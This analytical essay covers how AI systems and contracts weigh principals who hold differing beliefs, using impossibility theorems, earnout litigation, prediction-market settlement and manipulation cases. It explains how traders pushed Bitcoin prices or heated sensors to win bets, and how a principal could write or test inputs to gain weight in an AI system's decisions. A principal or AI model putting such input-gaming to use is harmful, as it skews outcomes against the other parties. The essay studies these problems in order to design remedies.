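When the principals' beliefs differ, no system with one set of beliefs and one fixed set of values can both count everyone and follow every preference they share. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a version of this in 1979, and Mongin proved others in 1995 and 1998. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2026) summarizes these results as showing that following every unanimous preference leads to dictatorship, in which the group's choices reflect only one member's preferences.

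In the cake example, Alice and Bob both prefer the color policy to halving. A robot that weights them equally scores halving at 20 and the color policy at 15, whatever it believes about the color, so it halves the cake. To prefer the color policy, it would have to adopt one owner's beliefs and give that owner more than about 71% of the weight. If half a cake were worth 26 instead of 20, both owners would still prefer the color policy, which they value at 27, but the robot would have to give one of them about 96% of the weight. As the gain from the bet shrinks, the required weight approaches 100%.

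Vaguer beliefs don't solve the problem. Nakamura studies people who consider many probability distributions possible and find some more plausible than others. Even if their views are otherwise very similar, the group still has to ignore someone unless there is a distribution that everyone considers most plausible.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find a similar problem among people who share the same vague beliefs. Suppose two politicians both think that the chance of some event is anywhere from 20% to 80%. A reform would give one of them 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the other the reverse. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because at one end of the range that politician would gain 10 on average from the reform. But their combined loss from the reform is 40 whether or not the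 event happens. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if a group must withhold this kind of judgment whenever all its members do, it usually has to ignore all but one member's values.

Each solution gives something up. Critch and Russell's policy follows the preferences that all the principals share at the start, but it gives up fixed values, since the weight it gives each principal changes with what the system observes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep a single belief and fixed values, but require the group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members agree on the probabilities involved. They prove that the group's beliefs are then a weighted combination of the members' beliefs, and its utility a weighted combination of their utilities. Raiffa had already argued in 1968 that a decision-maker with several expert advisers should average their probabilities and their utilities,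 even if the result went against a choice that all of them preferred.

An AI system built this way would split the cake equally, but it could still learn which principal forecasts better. In the example, the first principal gives a daily event a 60% chance and the second gives it 50%. After 100 days, the system would have 88% of its confidence in the first principal's model and would predict the event at about 59% for both. The second principal would lose influence over the predictions but keep half the weight in deciding the system's goals. However, both principals might have preferred the bet, given their own beliefs.

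Averaging also has a weakness when people hold private information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that a group may then have to follow a preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they knew. Suppose two analysts each give a venture a 50% chance of success, and the venture is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 80%. Each then privately reads a favorable report that is right 75% of the time. Both now estimate 75% and reject the venture. If the reports' errors are independent, pooling the reports would raise the estimate to 90%. The principals therefore need to exchange evidence even when their probabilities match.

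### Banning, capping and guaranteeing a minimum

Principals who want to avoid pure bets can use averaged beliefs and fixed weights, or require every deal to pass the no-betting test. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler imagine a regulator asking the parties to a large financial trade to produce one belief under which nobody loses, using utility functions that the regulator has set in advance. A regulator or an auditor could ask the same of the principals of an AI system. The principals would then lose any agreement that depends on the bet. Qu warns that the stricter tests, which require a deal to look good under every party's beliefs, may depress economic activity.

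A cap keeps those agreements while limiting what the loser can lose. If the purpose of the bet is to make an agreement possible, it only has to be large enough to do that. In the company sale, a fixed price of 51 leaves each side 7 short of its fallback, a combined shortfall of 14. Because the two forecasts differ by 50 percentage points, each unit of payment that depends on approval creates half a unit of expected gain, so the contingent payment must be at least 28. A price of 35.6 at signing and 28 on approval lets both sides break even by their own forecasts, and a slightly larger contingent payment would give both a reason to sign. The original 45 is well above that minimum, and most of a contingent payment of 95 would be a bet that the agreement doesn't need.

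An AI system can limit how fast the weights move. If it used only the square root of each day's change in the ratio, the better forecaster in the 60% and 50% example would have about 73% of the weight after 100 days instead of 88%. The principals could also confine the shift to the subject of the forecasts, so that a group that was wrong about a laboratory method would lose instrument time but keep its full say over the budget.

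The principals can also guarantee each other a minimum weight. With a floor of 25%, the worse forecaster in the same example would typically fall to that level after about 55 days, but the system would still count its interests. The floor doesn't prevent pure bets, since the principals can still lose the weight above it. How high the floor should be depends on what the principals could lose. Two firms that share a scheduling system might accept 10%, but people who depend on an AI system for medical care shouldn't have to stake any of that care on a forecast.

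## Settling what was observed

The cake example assumes that everyone can tell a red cake from a green one. If the robot opens the box and finds a brown cake with pink icing, Alice and Bob each have a reason to see the color they bet on. Before the robot opens the box, they could easily agree on a test, such as a particular camera's reading of the icing's color, because each still expects to win.

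### What a settlement clause has to fix

A settlement clause must specify the event, the measure that turns it into a result, the settlement source, the date, what happens if the source or the measure changes, and who hears disputes. The *settlement source* is the person, record or instrument that determines which outcome occurred. In the drug company sale, the promise of 45 more if the regulator approves specifies the event but almost nothing else.

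| | What "45 more on approval" leaves open | A repaired term |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Does a conditional approval count, or one in another country? | Marketing approval by this country's regulator, with or without conditions |
| Measure | Does approval for a small group of patients earn the full 45? | 45 if approval covers all the patients in the application, 20 if it covers fewer |
| Settlement source | Is a press report enough? | The entry in the regulator's public register |
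| Date | How long can the seller wait? | An entry dated December 31, 2028 or earlier |
| Changes | What if the regulator merges with another or closes the register? | The successor's decision counts, and if there is none, the arbitrator applies the same definition |
| Disputes | Who decides whether the entry meets the terms? | One named arbitrator, within 60 days, while the 45 sits in escrow |

The term about changes is the easiest to leave out because a regulator's procedures look permanent when the parties sign. The approval route in the Auris contract must have looked permanent too, before it became unavailable.

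An exact clause can still give a poor result. If the regulator's entry comes three days after the deadline, the seller loses all 45 although her forecast was nearly right. If the payment instead falls by 2 for each month of delay, a three-day delay reduces it too little to justify a lawsuit.

### When the source is a set of accounts

If the event is a sales or earnings target, the parties usually check whether it was met in the accounts of the company that was sold, and the buyer usually keeps those accounts. Chhabra's *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) lists the common disputes over them: the timing of expenses, the recognition of revenue, the accounting basis, reserves, and overhead that the parent company charges to the business.

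Small accounting entries can decide whether a payment is due. Suppose the seller gets an earnout if the business earns $10 million in a year, and the seller calculates that it earned $10.4 million.

| The buyer's accounting choice | Earnings for the year |
|---|---|
| Moves $600,000 of January's advertising into December | $9.8 million |
| Counts $700,000 of customers' advance payments as next year's revenue | $9.7 million |
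| Revalues the acquired inventory from $3 million to $3.5 million, then sells it | $9.9 million |
| Adds $500,000 to the reserve for unpaid bills | $9.9 million |
| Charges the business $500,000 for head-office services | $9.9 million |

Any one of these choices costs the seller her earnout. The inventory entry changes no cash, since it only raises the recorded cost of goods the company already owned. Chhabra points out that such choices can all stay within generally accepted accounting principles, so a clean audit doesn't settle the dispute. The parties can prevent much of this conflict by requiring the accounting methods the company used before the sale, listing the costs that don't count, and attaching a worked calculation to the contract.

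A revenue target avoids disputes about expenses, inventory, reserves and overhead, though the parties can still disagree about when a sale counts. This may be one reason revenue targets were five times as common as earnings targets in SRS Acquiom's sample of 2024 deals.

SRS Acquiom's *2024 M&A Claims Insights Report* (2024) covers 100 deals outside life sciences in which an earnout had come due. Sellers contested the result, at least in writing, in 28 of the deals, and got a larger payment in about five of those (17%). Three of the 100 earnouts went to a final judgment in court or arbitration. The sample leaves out contests that were still open, so the true dispute rate is probably higher. Renegotiation added $132 million for these sellers, less than 4% of the $3.6 billion that the earnouts could have paid. A seller therefore has a much better chance of protecting herself by negotiating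 the clause than by contesting the result.

Among the earnouts that paid anything, the median payment was 52% of the maximum. Partial success is common, so the parties should specify in the clause how much it earns.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets provide the largest public record of settled bets. Traders buy contracts that typically pay one dollar if an event occurs and nothing if it doesn't. One such market, Polymarket, runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers share. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects Polymarket's records from October 2020 to September 1, 2026, covering about 3.3 million markets and 1.9 billion trades.

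Polymarket settles many of its markets through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that the proposal stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. A challenge can send the question to people who hold UMA's tokens. They vote within about two to four days, and those who vote incorrectly lose part of their stake.

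Few proposals reach that point. Jia and colleagues identified 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those that UMA had settled. In their full record, traders disputed 4,334 of about 2.1 million proposals, or one in 490. Kota gives a higher rate, about 1.5%, but that is still far below the 28% for earnouts.

Several differences could explain the gap. Many Polymarket questions are about who won a game or whether a cryptocurrency reached some price, which anyone can check, and the traders don't keep the records themselves. A challenger also has to risk a bond, which may not be worthwhile for a small bet, so some wrong settlements probably go unchallenged.

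*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the challenges it examined arose because someone had proposed an outcome before the time set for settlement. These cases are easy because the date was already in the rules. The disputes that draw attention are about what the wording of the rules means.

### Disputes about the wording and the source

In January 2026 the US exchange Kalshi listed a contract titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" InGame notes that, read plainly, the title meant his death would settle the contract as yes. But under the contract's terms, if Khamenei left office solely because he had died, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last price before his death. After American and Israeli strikes killed him, someone with a contract last priced at 40 cents could therefore expect 40 cents instead of a dollar. The written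 rule was clear about death, but many people had bet based on the title. *Kalshi Is Sued Over 'Death Carveout' For Khamenei Trades* (Perera, 2026) reports that traders sued in a California federal court, accusing Kalshi of failing to disclose the clause properly.

Polymarket's rules for a similar contract, on whether Khamenei would be out by February 28, made no exception for death. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, traders there argued instead about the source the rules relied on, "a consensus of credible reporting". It was unclear whether the reports published on February 28 amounted to a consensus by the deadline.

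The same phrase had caused trouble in 2025, when Polymarket offered a bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that several major news outlets described his outfit at a NATO summit on June 24 as a suit, while some users said it didn't meet the definition. The market first settled as yes, then as no after a dispute, which agreed with UMA's decision about a similar outfit in May. In The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, a user accuses large holders of UMA tokens of manipulating the result.

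The suit clause left unclear whether press reports would settle the question or only serve as evidence. A repaired clause could pay out on yes if Reuters or the Associated Press published a photograph, taken between those dates, of Zelenskyy in a jacket and trousers of the same cloth. If the photograph left doubt, a tailor chosen in advance would decide, regardless of what the captions called the outfit.

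Verbs in a contract can cause as much trouble as nouns. US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, after traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade the country that year. Quartz reports that Polymarket decided the raid didn't count, because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Intentions can't be seen, so the contract would have been easier to settle if it had named something visible, such as American troops holding a town for a week. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a disagreement among traders about whether Polymarket's own US platform had gone "live" when the company opened it to a small group of testers.

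### Language models as settlers

A language model can read a rule and some news reports and then answer yes or no. Kota tested three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,189 Kalshi questions whose markets had closed in or after May 2025. For each question, all three models received the same search results, with up to ten sources published no later than a day after the settlement date.

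| Method | Share of answers that matched Kalshi's settlement |
|---|---|
| Answering no every time | 59% |
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| The three models debate, then answer | about 76% |
| The three models vote, weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| The vote, only where all three agree with high confidence (47% of questions) | 97.9% |

Voting barely helped because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. Debate made things worse, which Kota attributes to confident models with wrong answers persuading models that had been right.

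Accuracy also varied by subject, from above 92% for sports and financial questions to below 67% for questions about cryptocurrencies and companies. Kota also cites earlier systems. One from Chainlink Labs was correct on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency, and one from UMA was correct about 90% of the time and cost half a cent per question. Cryptocurrency questions often depend on a price at a given moment, which a data feed can supply more reliably than a search for articles.

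The models Kota tested were small or already old, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. But a better model won't fix a vague clause. The benchmark also treats Kalshi's settlement as correct, so it can't show whether a model would have settled a contested question more fairly than Kalshi did.

Kota proposes settling a question automatically when the models agree with high confidence and sending the rest to people. On this benchmark, the models would have settled about 560 questions with about 12 errors, leaving about 630 for people. Parties to a contract could divide questions the same way, as long as either side can appeal the automatic answers.

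### Making a false settlement unprofitable

Sending the hard cases to people helps only if those people don't gain from a wrong answer. In March 2025, Polymarket had a market with about $7 million in trading volume on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that someone proposed resolving it as yes although no qualifying agreement existed. Others challenged the proposal, but it became the final result. The UMA token holders who vote on such a question may also have bet on it, and under UMA's rules no independent party checks their vote.

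Liu and colleagues propose to make rigging such a vote cost more than it can earn. Before a vote, the system estimates the most that anyone could gain from a false result and divides it by the share of votes needed to control the outcome. If the possible gain is $1 million and half of the votes control the outcome, voters must stake at least $2 million. A group that controls the vote therefore risks at least the $1 million it could win. Voters can back several markets from one stake, but the system counts each market's requirement against the total, so no dollar is counted twice.

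The winning bettors get their money soon after the vote, but the voters' stakes stay locked for a review period. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can post a bond and appeal to a higher authority. If that authority agrees, the original payout still stands, but the voters who backed the false result lose their stakes, and that money compensates the users they harmed.

Voters also need an incentive to check the facts. In simulations based on past Polymarket and UMA data, a reward of about $120 or less was enough for 99% of the markets that the system accepted, assuming moderate costs for checking. Assuming high costs, the required reward stayed below $500.

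The proof assumes that every question has a correct answer that voters can check from public evidence, that someone appeals every corrupt result, and that the higher authority rules correctly. The scheme would therefore have helped with the minerals market, where the facts were clear, but not with the suit.

### When an AI system keeps the record

An AI system that settles bets between its principals usually relies on its own record. Critch and Russell compare such a system to someone arbitrating a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year matters to the arbitrator only because it determines who gets the money.

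In their model, the principals can disagree about the instruments as well as the world. Each has its own probabilities for what the system will observe in any given situation, so a principal who distrusts a sensor can allow for that before the system starts. Suppose that, of the two principals who give a daily event chances of 60% and 50%, the first thinks the sensor misses one event in six and the second trusts it. The first expects the log to show the event on 0.6 × 5/6 = 50% of days, and the second also expects 50%. Because their predictions about the log are the same, their weights never change, although they disagree about the world.

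The distrust has a price. If the sensor turns out to work perfectly, the first principal gains no weight for a correct forecast.

Discovering the fault afterwards is much worse. Suppose the first principal trusts the sensor, the event happens on 60 of the first 100 days, and the log records only 50. The ratio of the first principal's weight to the other's becomes 1.2⁵⁰ × 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the first principal has about 11% of the weight. With an accurate log, it would have had 88%.

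In the model, this principal cannot object, because the policy responds only to what the system recorded. A complaint could affect the system only if the designers treated it as another observation. Each principal would then need beliefs about when the other would complain and how honestly.

A principal can partly protect itself by assigning some probability to a faulty sensor. If the first principal had given a 10% chance to the one-in-six fault, it would have had about 18% of the weight after the 100 days instead of 11%. If the log went on showing the event half the time, its weight would settle near 9% instead of falling towards zero. With a sound sensor, its weight after 100 days would have been 87% instead of 88%. But this precaution only helps against faults that the principal thought of in advance.

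### What the designer has to add

The first addition is a set of sensors that all the principals accept, with a definition of what the readings mean. The laboratory policy that gives more instrument time to whichever group has "produced better results so far" is as vague as the suit clause. A clearer version might measure the share of each group's experiments that a third laboratory managed to repeat in the previous three months.

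Several sensors are better than one if they fail for different reasons. If three sensors are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. Sensors that share a manufacturer or a data feed may fail together, as Kota's models did when they made the same mistakes.

The principals also need a log that nobody can change undetected. One common design gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so a principal who saved yesterday's fingerprint can detect the change. Fingerprints can't show that an entry was true when the system made it, so the log should keep the raw readings as well as the system's interpretation. Someone else can then repeat the judgment.

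That person is the arbiter, whom the principals should name before the system starts. The system shouldn't judge its own log. A second AI model could handle routine questions, as in Kota's proposal, if a person decides the rest. The arbiter should decide only what happened and whether the definition covers it, because a principal who is losing will be tempted to reargue the whole bargain. A time limit on challenges, perhaps two weeks after each reading, stops the principals from reopening years of observations.

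Finally, the policy needs a default action while a dispute is open. A company can leave a contested payment in escrow, but an AI system that schedules instruments has to give the next hour to someone. It could keep using the weights from before the contested reading. The principal whose weight that reading would reduce would then gain from every day of delay, so the policy should require a principal to pledge some of its own instrument time with each challenge and forfeit it if the challenge fails.

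The weights are easy to correct after a ruling. Their ratio is a product of one factor per observation, so the system can apply the right factor late and get the same ratio as if it had never made the mistake. But it can't take back hours it has already given out, so the policy has to specify how to make up the wronged group's loss, for example with hours from the other group's share over the following month.

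The right default depends on how much harm a wrong action would do while the arbiter deliberates. A laboratory can split the contested hours evenly for a week with little harm. But if two principals of a hospital system that orders vaccine disagree about a case count during an outbreak, the system should by default order enough to protect patients if the higher count is right, rather than halve the order.

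## Stopping parties from making their own prediction come true

An arbiter and a reliable log can establish what happened, but they don't help if one party caused it in order to win. A party's stake is the difference between what it gets under one outcome and what it gets under the other. The party has a reason to interfere when its stake, multiplied by the change in probability it can cause, exceeds what it would give up by interfering. This incentive to change the outcome or the record is the *influence problem*, a form of moral hazard.

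### When interference pays

In the company sale, approval raises the value of the business to the buyer from 20 to 100. If better trials would raise the chance of approval by 50 percentage points, they would add 0.5 × 80 = 40 to the expected value of the business, so they are worth running at any cost below 40. But a buyer who owes the seller 45 on approval keeps only 35 of the 80, so the trials are worth only 0.5 × 35 = 17.5 to him. If they cost 30, he skips them even though he would still gain from approval, and the two sides together lose an expected 10.

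The table shows how much each side would spend to raise the chance of approval by 50 percentage points, depending on the payment due on approval.

| Payment on approval | Most the buyer would spend | Most the seller would spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 28 | 26 | 14 |
| 45 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 80 | 0 | 40 |
| 95 | He would pay up to 7.5 to *lower* the chance by 50 points | 47.5 |

The contingent payment shifts the incentive to make the drug succeed from the buyer, who now runs the trials, to the seller, who doesn't. Even a payment of 28, the smallest that makes the sale possible, weakens the buyer's incentive, and at 95 he gains if the drug fails. The seller can sometimes fix this by sharing the cost of the trials. If they cost 30 and each side pays 15, both sides gain, provided that the seller knows the trials are possible and can check that the buyer ran them.

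Sometimes the parties want the agreement to influence the outcome. The 5% bonus and 5% penalty on a $100,000 extension give the builder a stake of $10,000 in finishing on time. If a second carpenter would raise his chance of doing so by 40 percentage points, he will pay up to $4,000 for one. The bonus works because the builder has control over the finishing date and gains from the result the homeowner wants. It also gives him a reason to rush the wiring, so she should hold back part of the price until an inspector has seen the work.

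### Johnson & Johnson and the surgical robots

In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots. It paid $3.4 billion in cash and promised up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's devices reached ten milestones between 2020 and 2024. As Holmes, Halper and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, much of Auris's value lay in the future of two devices: Monarch, used to diagnose and treat lung cancer, and iPlatform, a robot for general surgery. J&J also had a competing robot, Verb, whose success would not trigger any of these payments.

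The sellers had foreseen this danger and bargained for protection. J&J had to pursue the milestones with the effort it usually gave its own "priority medical device products". It could not act in order to avoid a payment, or consider the cost of the earnout when making decisions. But it could consider ten factors, including safety, the difficulty of approval, competition and expected profit.

Within weeks of the closing, J&J started "Project Manhattan", a contest between iPlatform and Verb that the loser was unlikely to survive. iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the two projects, which turned iPlatform into a "parts shop for Verb". J&J also gave up the strategy behind the milestones, which was to win approval for a basic version first and add harder procedures later.

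The milestones named the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After the sale, the FDA told J&J that iPlatform would need "De Novo" review, a usually slower route for new kinds of device. According to *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, a summary of the case by the Delaware law firm Potter Anderson, iPlatform was still on track to meet the milestones by the new route. J&J nonetheless treated the change as ending its obligation. It wrote the earnout off its books, stopped rewarding employees for reaching the milestones, later halted iPlatform, and paid none of the $2.35 billion.

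Fortis Advisors, representing Auris's former shareholders, sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, arguing that J&J had undermined the milestones and misled Auris about one of them. In September 2024, after a trial, Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled for Fortis and awarded more than $1 billion. She found that J&J had breached its duty of effort by holding the contest with Verb, merging the two teams, abandoning the approval strategy and changing employee incentives. She compared J&J's efforts with those it had made for Velys, an orthopedic robot it had treated as a priority.

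She also found fraud. J&J's chief executive had told Auris that a $100 million Monarch milestone was "highly certain", although J&J's deal team had learned ten days earlier that the FDA was investigating a patient's death in a study of the catheter on which the milestone depended. J&J had influenced Auris's forecast rather than the event, and Auris accepted a contingent payment in place of more cash.

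J&J appealed, and the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on January 12, 2026. J&J first argued that Will had rewritten the contract by requiring it to seek De Novo approval instead of the 510(k) clearance named in the first milestone. Will had relied on the implied covenant of good faith, a doctrine that lets a court fill a gap when something unforeseeable happens. The Supreme Court agreed with J&J on this point. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues explain in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* that the FDA had publicly announced it was modernizing the 510(k) pathway and had warned Auris that iPlatform might not qualify. Auris had also received some reassurance before the closing, but the parties could have written "or any successor pathway" into the contract and didn't.

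The court rejected J&J's argument that losing the first milestone made the later ones impossible too. Once iPlatform had De Novo approval for one use, it could serve as its own precedent for 510(k) clearance of others, and Will had found that the extra burden was immaterial. J&J therefore should have sought De Novo approval as a step towards the remaining milestones.

J&J also argued that the ten factors preserved its business judgment. The court held that the factors let J&J choose among reasonable paths to the milestones, but not take actions that "predictably undermined" the milestones in favor of other business goals. On this reading, a buyer can breach its duty without intending to avoid the payment. The court also upheld the fraud finding, because J&J was at least recklessly indifferent to whether its assurance was true.

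The parties then had to recalculate the damages. According to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis, the final judgment of January 26 was about $811 million, the largest earnout award in Delaware's history. That is about a third of the maximum earnout, and it came nearly seven years after the closing.

Nobody could know whether the milestones would have been met if J&J had tried. So Will multiplied each payment by the chance of earning it that the parties had estimated at the time of the merger, which was 75% for the first milestone and 85% for the others. A buyer that doesn't make an honest effort can therefore have to pay according to the old forecast, even if trying would have failed.

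### Pushing a price across the line

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, launched on February 12, 2026, pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price at the end of the window is at least its price at the start. At first, the contract settled on one price reading at each end, supplied by Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Anyone who holds the contract can also trade Bitcoin, and so move the price that decides the bet.

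In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026, revised November) looked for traders doing this. They combined more than 60 million trades in the contract, taken from a public blockchain, with records from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, from July 2025 to April 8, 2026. Net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of a window rose by about 50% after the contract launched. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows that were still close to even as in the rest. About a quarter of the price move in those close windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

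Dai and colleagues then selected the 1,613 windows, a tenth of the total, in which the final burst was largest compared with the window's normal trading. The table shows how often the less likely side won.

| Market's confidence in the favorite, ten seconds before the end | Underdog's wins in normal windows | Underdog's wins when the burst backed it |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
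| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

The influence condition explains why a trader would try to move the price in a market about 30 times larger than the contract's own. Suppose a trader holds 20,000 contracts that each pay $1 if an unlikely outcome happens, and pushing the Bitcoin price raises that outcome's chance from 1% to 34%. The contracts gain $6,600 in expected value. If the trader buys $2 million of Bitcoin and sells it moments later for 0.05% less, the push costs $1,000 plus fees.

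Dai and colleagues labelled 821 of the contract's 243,000 or so wallets as manipulators. In the 1,613 windows, these wallets made $8.2 million, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million. The labelled wallets roughly broke even in the other windows.

The wallet figures are weaker evidence than the price data. Dai and colleagues identified the wallets by their profits in those windows and could not see who had placed the orders on Binance, so some of the wallets may belong to traders who were just lucky. They also considered whether market makers were trading Bitcoin only to offset their own risk. But a market maker has almost no risk to offset once one side is more than 90% likely to win, and this kind of trading would normally build up during the window instead of happening all at once at the end.

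The best evidence came from a rule change. From August 14, Polymarket settled the contract on the average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the result only a sixth as much. The extra burst in close windows disappeared. When a large burst backed an underdog against a favorite with at least 90% confidence, the underdog now won 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% in normal windows. The 921 wallets that met the criteria for manipulators in the 79 days before the change made $7.4 million in the suspect windows during that time, but only $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Some of that fall would be expected because the wallets were chosen as past winners, but the underdogs' results involve no such selection.

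### Tampering with a thermometer

A party who can't change an event may still be able to change how it is recorded. On April 15, 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above the temperature anywhere else in Paris. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Polymarket user who had bet on a high of 22°C that day won $21,398, and that meteorologists concluded the rise could not have been natural.

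*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy and her CNN colleagues, describes two unexpected spikes in a sensor's readings in April, each matched by successful bets. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* puts the total winnings at about $34,000. The claim about the hair dryer comes from a social media post. The French weather service, Météo-France, examined the sensor's data, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Météo-France's spokesman declined to discuss the possible tampering further.

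Polymarket had priced one of the temperatures at less than a 1% chance, so a small bet could win a large payout. Such long odds make a bet look harmless to the other side, but they also give the bettor a reason to tamper with the record that settles it.

### What the remedies cost

To reduce the risk that one of them makes its own prediction come true, parties can lower the stake, limit how much anyone can change the result, or penalize interference. Each approach requires them to give up something they wanted.

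A duty of effort makes interference more expensive, because a buyer who neglects the target may have to pay damages. But it can lead to years of litigation, and it gives the buyer less freedom to run what it bought. J&J had to match its treatment of its own priority products, but the contract didn't define a priority product. Weinstein and colleagues suggest naming the comparison products. They add that a buyer held to its own standards may be able to lower them by putting less effort into its other products. A duty based on what other companies do avoids this, but there may be no comparable company, especially in drug development.

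If the parties choose an event that neither can affect, they have no incentive to try to change it. In August 2026, Gil reported in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* that Kalshi would use the Weather Company's data to verify some of its weather contracts, a category on course for $1.1 billion in trading a year. The airport case suggests that someone can heat a temperature sensor even though no bettor can warm Paris itself, so such contracts need readings from several stations or a source that gamblers can't reach. The larger drawback is that an event outside both parties' control may not be the one they disagree about. The drug company's buyer and seller could bet on whether the regulator approves a rival's drug, but the result might be weak evidence about their own.

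A cap on the stake reduces a party's incentive to make its own prediction come true. Smart, Mark and colleagues note in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) that much of the evidence for these markets' accuracy comes from platforms with strict limits, such as PredictIt's $3,500 per market, while newer platforms allow positions worth millions. In their simulations, a rich trader with a mistaken view could push the price away from the truth for a time, and for longer when others copied the price. The simulations concern influence on the price rather than the event, but a limit helps with both. The limit should apply to the payout as well as the money staked, because $3,500 spent on contracts at ten cents each can win $35,000. A trader with several accounts can evade a cap, and in a company sale a cap below 28 would prevent the deal.

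Using an average reduces the effect of any single attempt to move the measure, as Polymarket's 60-second average did. A longer contract also helps. In Dai and colleagues' model, a manipulator can win only if the price is near the contract's threshold at the end, which becomes less likely as more ordinary trading takes place first. The final burst of trading rose by about 7% in Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, compared with 50% in the five-minute one. But someone who needs protection against the price at noon gets protection against the average around noon instead, and a seller paid on three years of revenue has to wait longer than one paid on a single year.

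The parties can also bar anyone who can affect an event from betting on it. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that Kalshi banned and fined several political candidates in April for betting on themselves. Polymarket has investigated dozens of bets on the midterm elections, and a person familiar with the inquiries told NPR that the company had referred at least two to its regulator. A candidate who bets on her own victory has a reason to campaign harder, which harms no one, but one who bets on her own defeat can easily lose on purpose. But the ban also keeps out well-informed people, so the market price reflects less of what they know.

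In a company sale, complete separation is rarely possible because the buyer has bought control. The seller could keep running the trials until the regulator decides, on a budget fixed in advance. This would give her a reason to pursue approval, but also to ignore everything else the buyer wants from the business.

### Principals who control an AI system's input

Under Critch and Russell's theorem, a principal who writes some of the system's observations gains weight, because it can predict them perfectly.

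Suppose Alice flips a coin ten times before she and Bob agree on the system's policy, and keeps the results secret. She supplies a prior that includes them, and later sends the ten results to the system in a message. Her prior gave that sequence a probability of 1, while Bob's gave it 1/1,024 because he considered every sequence equally likely. The ratio of her weight to his therefore rises by a factor of 1,024, so if they started with equal weight, she now has 99.9% of it. A principal who correctly predicts a daily event at 60%, against a rival's 50%, would typically need about 344 days to gain as much. An ordinary email contains far more than ten bits of information that its recipient couldn't have predicted.

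This breaks the theorem's assumption that the principals know one another's priors, which Critch and Russell call "critical". If Bob had known that Alice was certain of the ten flips, and why, he would have become certain of them too. Both priors would then have predicted the message equally well, and the weights would not have changed.

Bob needs to know the reason for Alice's forecast as well as the forecast. If Alice announces the sequence she expects but hides that she will write the message, Bob may think her certainty is absurd and bet against it. The policy is then Pareto-optimal by their stated beliefs, but Bob still loses nearly everything. Each principal should therefore disclose which inputs it can write or alter.

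A principal can gain in this way without acting in bad faith. A manager who sends the system a report in the same format every Friday can predict her own messages better than her colleagues can. If she supplies an accurate model of her habits, the system gives her interests more weight each week because she uses it, even though she has shown no better judgment about anything she and her colleagues disagree on.

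Principals can also try to influence what the system observes after they have agreed. For the two principals who give a daily event chances of 60% and 50%, the first day's reading makes a difference of ten percentage points to each one's weight in every later decision. That may be enough reason to tamper with a sensor or bring about the event. The model also separates the system sharply from its environment, which Critch calls inappropriate if someone can copy or simulate the system. A principal with a private copy could test messages on it to find the ones that shift the most weight.

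The remedies used in contracts also apply here, with some changes. The principals can list the inputs allowed to change the weights and leave out any that one of them can write. The system would still read Alice's messages and act on them, but it would not count them as evidence that she forecasts well. The principals would lose any gain they expected from betting on the excluded inputs.

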